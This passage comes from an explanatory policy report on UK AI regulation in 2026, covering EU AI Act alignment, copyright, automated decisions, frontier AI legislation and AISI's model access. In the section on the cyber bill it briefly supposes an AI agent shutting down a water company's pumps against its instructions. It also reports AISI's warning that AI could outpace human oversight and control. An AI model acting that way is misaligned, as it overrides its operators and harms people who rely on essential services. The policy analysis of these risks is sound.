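Some duties apply already. The company must take steps to help its staff understand AI, though the Omnibus softened this requirement. The Act's transparency rule applies if the company adds a chatbot that interviews applicants. A feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video would probably be illegal in Dublin.

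The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. If the company in this example has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. The Omnibus extended this protection to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but are not yet large. They and smaller firms also get simpler paperwork, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) cautions that many substantive requirements stay the same.

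None of this applies in Leeds. The employer must obey the Equality Act and UK data protection law, but nobody has to assess the software before it goes on sale. The EU Act could still apply to the Leeds employer if it used the software to help its Dublin office choose staff.

The Belfast sale is more complicated because Northern Ireland follows a list of EU laws, mostly on goods, under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that avoids a hard border in Ireland. The AI Act was not on the list when the EU passed it, and the UK and the EU would both have to agree to add it. Unless they do, the Belfast sale is much like the Leeds one, except that Northern Ireland has its own discrimination laws in place of most of the Equality Act.

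The Omnibus may still bring some EU AI rules into Northern Ireland through machinery law. It took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Northern Ireland already follows that law, including later amendments. An AI safety system in a factory robot would therefore probably have to meet EU requirements in Belfast but not in Leeds.

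### Does the Brussels effect make divergence pointless?

The Brussels effect is the tendency of firms to follow EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in the EU. If British exporters will follow the AI Act anyway, different British rules may seem to offer them no benefit.

This is partly right for the CV-screening company. Once it has checked its data for bias and built in logs for Dublin, it would save little by maintaining a worse version for Leeds. But the Act doesn't require the Leeds employer to put a competent person in charge of oversight or keep the logs, and no British regulator could use it against the company for switching off a safeguard for British customers. An applicant in Leeds might therefore benefit from better software without having the Act's legal protections.

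A firm that sells only in Britain has no reason to follow the EU AI Act. If Parliament copied the Act, such a firm would take on new costs without gaining new customers. There seems to be no reliable count of how many British AI firms sell only in Britain.

Nobody has measured the full cost of complying with the high-risk rules either, so the €500,000 a year quoted in the Lords is a forecast. For food and plant health rules, the Cabinet Office's *'Cutting Costs' (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) projects that alignment with the EU will add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040. Without a similar government estimate for AI, neither side can show that alignment would pay for itself or that its costs would be ruinous.

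The Brussels effect is much stronger for general-purpose models, because it is expensive to train a separate one for each market. If EU law makes a developer test a model more carefully before release, British users will usually benefit too. But Britain has no authority over the developer, so AISI has to ask for information that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand. The AI Office can also impose fines, and the Omnibus gave it more power over products that developers build on their own models.

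The Brussels effect weakens the case for a separate British standard for exported software, and even more so for general-purpose models. It does not settle what duties British employers should have to the people they assess, or whether Britain needs its own power over developers.

### The leaked plan and the bill that followed

Ministers in Starmer's government disagreed in 2026 about how much EU law Britain should adopt. A plan leaked in April would have let ministers adopt EU laws without full parliamentary approval, to create something close to a single market with the EU. Technology ministers briefed the Financial Times against the plan and were especially worried that Britain would end up with the EU's AI rules, according to *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (Chandler, 2026).

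The ministers mainly argued that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment. An unnamed source added that Britain would need opt-outs, which are hard to win from the EU, and that American companies had invested in Britain because of that freedom. The ministers also feared that alignment would pull Britain away from the US, including in the dispute over the digital services tax, and that "Made in Europe" rules would restrict whose technology the British government could buy.

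The investment argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Chandler reported that UK-based companies raised £7.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, led by Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, and Wayve, which makes self-driving software. The EU AI Act has little to do with data centres, and Wayve's investors evidently weren't put off by the dedicated law on self-driving vehicles that the UK Parliament passed in 2024. The fear about "Made in Europe" looks exaggerated, because the draft EU law at the centre of that policy left AI out of its list of strategic sectors. *UK-EU Regulatory Divergence Tracker* (Reland, 2026), a survey by the research group UK in a Changing Europe, found that British content would count towards the law's quotas anyway.

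The government introduced the resulting *European Partnership Bill* in the Commons on 26 November 2026. The bill does not include AI. It names two agreements with the EU, one on food and plant health and one linking the two carbon markets. Ministers could use regulations to give effect in Britain to EU laws under those agreements, including later amendments. This dynamic alignment would apply only in those two fields.

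A future government could still extend the bill to AI using a clause that sets up a process for adding further treaties, but Britain and the EU would first have to agree a treaty on AI. Douglas Alexander, a minister, called the November agreement with the EU "a floor" and "not a ceiling" in a speech reported in the Scotland Office's *Europe Partnership, not separation, is the answer for Britain* (2026).

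The UK-EU talks treat AI as a subject for cooperation. A proposed "digital partnership" would have the two sides work more closely on AI and cybersecurity, according to Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. The main results of the summit on 20 November were in other areas. Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*, for the pro-European campaign Best for Britain, lists a youth scheme and the food and carbon agreements.

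### What techUK wants instead

The trade association techUK wants closer ties with the EU without full alignment. In September 2026 it published *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age*, which argued that divergence was already costing businesses money. It called for mutual recognition agreements and an "AI assurance partnership" between AISI and the AI Office, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026).

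Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, the EU would accept a British body's certification that a product meets EU rules. This would help a company whose AI needs an outside inspection, such as a medical device maker. It would do little for the CV-screening company, which assesses its own product. That company would benefit more if the EU accepted British rules as equivalent to its own, but Britain has no comparable rules. The EU has already turned down a British proposal for mutual recognition of product testing, although Reland notes that it is about to open talks with South Korea on the same thing.

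The partnership between AISI and the AI Office is more realistic because it needs no new British law. The two bodies already work together on AI safety, and Britain helps develop AI standards through the European standards organisations (Niestadt, *EU-UK digital cooperation*, European Parliament briefing, 2026). *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), an Oxford paper, suggests they could also agree on what counts as an AI "incident", share incident reports, and research together how to set thresholds for dangerous models. It advises against sharing companies' proprietary information, which matters for AISI because companies give it access to their models voluntarily.

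techUK has also warned about a problem that adopting EU rules might not solve. In *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026), it argued that the EU increasingly treats a supplier's nationality as a substitute for trustworthiness, and put the cost of shutting Britain out at up to £22.34 billion over five years. This is a lobby group's upper estimate for technology as a whole. A British cloud company could follow every EU rule and still lose a contract because it was British.

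The case for full alignment is stronger on rights than on trade. Job applicants in Leeds would have the same protection as those in Dublin, and companies would have one set of rules to learn. But copying the Act would not by itself improve access to the EU market. The CV-screening company would still need a representative in the EU and have to register there. Better access would require a treaty, and EU governments have said Britain should pay into EU regional funds under any further deal that gives it access to the single market.

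Dynamic alignment would also mean accepting changes that Britain had no vote on. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) called it a fundamental change in the relationship that would require more scrutiny by Parliament and more British lobbying in Brussels. The AI Act is awkward to align with dynamically because it changes often. Within two years of it taking effect, the EU had postponed the Act's main duties, redefined "safety component" and added new bans.

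The case for staying apart is that Britain can act on specific problems without waiting for the EU. Its law against sexual deepfake tools passed in April 2026, while the EU's ban on such systems took effect on 2 December. The two sides reached similar rules without agreeing to align. Staying apart also costs exporters less than it sounds, because Britain has no AI law of its own for them to comply with. They would be worse off if Britain passed one that demanded much the same tests as the EU in a different format, which is when techUK's mutual recognition would matter most.

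### Automated decisions and the flow of data

Britain has already diverged on automated decisions, and the EU has so far accepted it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies to use software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Britain kept this rule after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026.

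British law now allows most such decisions, with safeguards. Osborne Clarke explains that the company must tell people about the decision, let them put their side and challenge it, and provide human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

If the Dublin employer lets the CV software reject applicants with no human involved, the decision must fall under one of the three exceptions. Consent is a doubtful one, because someone who needs a job can't easily refuse. The employers in Leeds and Belfast can usually go ahead if they provide the safeguards. This is a real saving for them, but the safeguards depend on rejected applicants knowing their rights and using them.

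The EU could have responded by restricting data transfers. Personal data flows freely from the EU to Britain under the Commission's adequacy decisions, which find that British protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without them, a British company would need special contracts or other legal arrangements to receive data about its Irish customers' applicants. In December 2025, six months after Parliament passed the new Act, the Commission renewed the decisions until 27 December 2031.

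This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that Britain can loosen a rule without losing access to the EU, at least when the change is moderate. The EU's highest court has twice struck down the Commission's data arrangements with the United States, and someone could challenge the British decisions too. The EU may also move closer to Britain, since its legislators are still negotiating changes to the GDPR in another part of the Digital Omnibus.

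### Copyright

Aligning with EU copyright law would loosen the rules for AI developers. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Researchers at universities and similar bodies can do so even if the owner objects. In Britain the exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that wants to copy protected books or pictures there to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

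The United States has no specific rule on copying works to train AI. Its courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use", based on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training, but the judge in Anthropic's case refused to excuse its library of pirated books. Following the US would therefore give developers more freedom than British law does, but less certainty than a written exception.

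British copyright law is strict, but developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging among other things that it had copied Getty's photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model didn't store the photographs.

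Creators and publishers say that AI companies use their work without payment to build products that compete with it. They object to an opt-out because it makes authors responsible for stopping the copying, and a notice on a photographer's own website doesn't cover copies on other sites. They want developers to buy licences and disclose what they used. Developers reply that they can't realistically negotiate with the owners of billions of works, and that they will train their models abroad if Britain requires licences. The Getty case supports both sides to some extent, because it shows that developers can avoid British law by training abroad and that British creators may get nothing when they do.

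The government once preferred an opt-out similar to the EU's but has since dropped it. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told peers in January 2026 that ministers were having "a genuine reset moment", and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said there was no workable opt-out on the table. The government has also piloted a marketplace where owners can license digitised cultural material, which could make licensing easier if enough join.

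By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was citing the unchanged law as a safeguard. He said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain because of copyright. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. Developers can train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission will normally face a lawsuit from the copyright owners rather than prosecution.

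British creators may get some help from the EU in the meantime. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, and the EU intends this to apply wherever they train their models. A British novelist who uses a machine-readable opt-out might therefore have some protection even from a model trained in Texas, although she would have to rely on the AI Office to enforce the rule.

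## The dispute over a frontier AI law under Andy Burnham, July to December 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy since the white paper. Peers pressed ministers on the future of the department's AI strategy and funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Several parts of Whitehall now share the work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, joined the cabinet and speaks for the Cabinet Office. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, runs a department that covers science and innovation as well as trade. Patrick Vallance chairs an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham.

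The new government sounded more open to legislation than the old one. In March Narayan had said that AISI did not need more statutory powers. In August he told Paul Sandle of Reuters that ministers would look at regulation if it seemed the right tool. A government spokesperson went a little further in September, in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026): "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." Two parliamentary committees had more definite ideas about what should replace that framework.

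### Two committees, two kinds of law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its proposal on 14 September, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It focused mainly on people affected by AI. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to their customers, who often know less about the system and can do less to fix it.

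The committee asked for an AI Act, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others, with strong sanctions. This is close to the structure of the EU AI Act, though Parliament could copy it without promising to follow every later change to the EU law. The committee also considered prior approval for high-risk activities. This could be stricter than the EU's rules, since most companies with systems on the EU's high-risk list assess those systems themselves.

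The delay to the EU's own high-risk duties is a good argument for caution in Britain, which would be starting without an AI regulator. But a British law could borrow the EU's technical standards once they exist, which would save time and help exporters.

The second proposal came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, concentrated on frontier AI and found ten gaps in British law, many of them concerning information. No law guarantees AISI access to a model before release, and developers don't have to report serious incidents, produce evidence that a model is safe or let independent experts verify their claims. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

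Another gap is that ministers lack the power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. They also have too little control over what a developer does with a model inside the company, where staff may use it well before customers can. There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. The committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way. The remaining gaps are that Britain has never defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and that victims have inadequate ways to get compensation.

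To fill these gaps, the committee suggested combining targeted laws with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argued that these measures would promote growth, because businesses and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust. Trust probably does matter, but the committee's headline figure is weak support for a safety law. The OECD estimate it cites, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, doesn't show how much of that gain depends on new rules.

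Of the two proposed laws, the human rights committee's bill would do more for a job applicant in Leeds rejected by a CV-screening program. The proposal from Byrne's committee would deal better with a model that helps someone attack a power station, because the developer is often the only party that can prevent the attack. Oli Ritchie made this argument in August in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. A bank can supervise its own chatbot, but it can't stop a criminal from using someone else's model to hack it.

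Parliament could pass both laws, but ministers might have time for only one. Byrne's is closer to Labour's 2024 manifesto and would impose duties on far fewer companies. It also overlaps with existing foreign law. The EU and California already require incident reports, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

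The government has no frontier AI bill, but it has added an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens the cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It also requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Backbenchers had already tried to use the bill to regulate AI. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed an amendment called *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It provided for emergency powers over both in cases where an AI system running in a data centre had helped to compromise important computer networks. In the Lords, Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI models and agents.

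Ministers moved in the same direction during the autumn. In early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how to use the bill against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled its amendment a week later.

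Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explained that the clause could cover an AI developer based anywhere in the world as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Ministers described a more modest purpose, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarised as helping the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after a consultation with industry.

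Smith complained that ministers had introduced sweeping powers at the last stage when Parliament could properly amend the bill. Her criticism is fair, especially because the details are left to secondary legislation, which MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject as a whole. Her warning about the clause's reach is harder to assess. The clause applies only where there is a link to an essential service in Britain, but the most popular models probably all have a customer in energy or health care.

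Even on Smith's broad reading, the clause falls well short of a frontier AI law. It seems designed for cases such as an AI agent that manages a water company's pumps and shuts them down against its instructions. It is much less clear that it would cover a model that helps someone design a pathogen, since no essential service need be involved, or a model that its developer has trained but not yet released. It also does not deal with whistleblowers or compensation.

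The bill had still not become law at the end of November. By then ministers were promising another amendment, after a cyber-attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The amendment would commit them to review whether the bill's rules should also apply to government services.

### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development, and AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up their work. They thought AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's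 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. He then set out four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published in a transcript:

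- control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent verification: outside experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, check how well developers are managing the risks
- AI for good: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from bad actors

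Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's Miami meeting, where Britain takes over the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and that the Budget had provided £500 million for cyber defence, testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

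The G20 is a sensible place to try this because the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, are both members, and neither would have to accept British or European law. Burnham also borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump. But the G20 works by consensus and its agreements aren't normally binding, so the Compact could end up like the Paris declaration that Britain refused to sign for being too vague. It could also come too late, since the leaders' summit is in November 2027 and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

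Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report, which is true of at least the second and third. The main difference is that the committee wants legal duties, while the government is asking companies to cooperate. Byrne asked whether they would, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluation of its work. The evaluator, METR, had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is what AISI's directors were worried about. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers to accelerate, but under a voluntary system the company decides what the public sees.

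Burnham replied that his principles had come partly from conversations with the companies and that some people in the industry were asking governments to intervene.

### Would a law cost Britain access to frontier models?

On 6 December Reynolds went on the BBC to explain why the government would not legislate. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He was more worried that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed one. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He argued that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and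 no rules. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Her position is compatible with Reynolds's if companies agree to the tests voluntarily.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain does this with foreign cars and medicines, and the EU AI Act applies to American developers in the same way.

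Reynolds is right that a British law could not prevent a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model. Byrne's own committee accepted that the developers of most of the leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Byrne's approach would also do little about open-weight models, which people can download from abroad for free. But a law could be useful without removing all the risk. If developers had to report serious incidents, for example, British hospitals and banks would have earlier warning of problems with software they use.

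The claim about access is easier to test. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Smith cited the overall percentages as evidence that regulatory friction already keeps models out of Britain.

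The details are less favourable to Reynolds. Most of the regulatory trouble came from data protection law, especially over training on personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked most capable at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could build products on the model immediately. Delays have also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

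These figures are inconclusive, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A developer might tolerate a rule while it can't be fined for breaking it. The American state laws are an even weaker test. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, is a small burden for a large developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state, so boycotting it would be difficult for them. The stricter duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect.

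The risk therefore depends on what the British law would require. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on the UK's approach to AI regulation, argued that companies might leave the British market if Britain imposed requirements they didn't already meet elsewhere. It recommended that Britain align with the commitments companies had already made and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. A British duty to report incidents, in the same form as the EU's, would give developers very little reason to leave. Reynolds has a stronger case when it comes to a duty to hand each new model to a government body before release, which would go beyond EU law.

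He also assumes that companies would be the ones to withdraw access, when the more serious threat so far has come from Washington. The companies have not always opposed regulation. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, an American think tank. But in 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of its Mythos model. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. Britain had no frontier AI law when Anthropic pulled the models, and this did not protect its access. A law could still make matters worse if the Trump administration treated it as an attack on American companies.

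Building British frontier models would reduce this dependence but would be expensive. In a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, researchers argued that a country with limited resources currently gets more protection from a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure than from a pound spent on training an advanced model.

### AISI's voluntary access and its legal status

Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to The Guardian, as relayed by Constantin. That access is more at risk than the public's access to AI products. A company that withdrew a product from Britain would lose paying customers, but it could stop showing AISI its unreleased models without losing any revenue.

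Narayan told Sandle that AISI sees almost every Western frontier model before release, and that only the United States has similar access. The Trump administration briefly asked developers to stop sharing models. Narayan said in October that ministers had since spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

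This partly supports both sides. Voluntary access survived a serious challenge, and ministers can reasonably ask why they should put it at risk. But they had to negotiate for access that Byrne's committee thinks the law should guarantee, and another request from Washington might last longer.

Labour promised in January 2025 to make AISI a statutory body, and its status still matters to the dispute. Ministers could make it permanent in law without giving it new powers, which would make it harder for a later government to abolish but change little for the companies. They could also give it the right to demand models, which would close one of the ten gaps but turn it from a research partner into something like an inspector.

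A third option is to keep AISI as a technical adviser and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. Companies could then keep talking to AISI's scientists without dealing directly with the people who might fine them. This would only work if the law limited what AISI could pass on, because developers would otherwise have the same reason to be guarded as before. The regulator would still need some of AISI's results, or it would have to repeat the tests.

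### Public opinion

Polls suggest that the public is closer to Byrne's view than to Reynolds's. In 2025 City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that three-quarters of the public backed statutory regulatory powers for AISI, while only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute survey that Chris Holmes cited in the Lords also suggests that the public is closer to Byrne's view.

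Survey respondents can support regulation without giving anything up, and these figures don't show how many people would still want it if new models arrived in Britain months late. They also don't show whether voters would prefer the EU's approach or the American one. Someone who wants AISI to have legal powers might be happy with a short law covering a few developers, or might want the whole of the EU AI Act.
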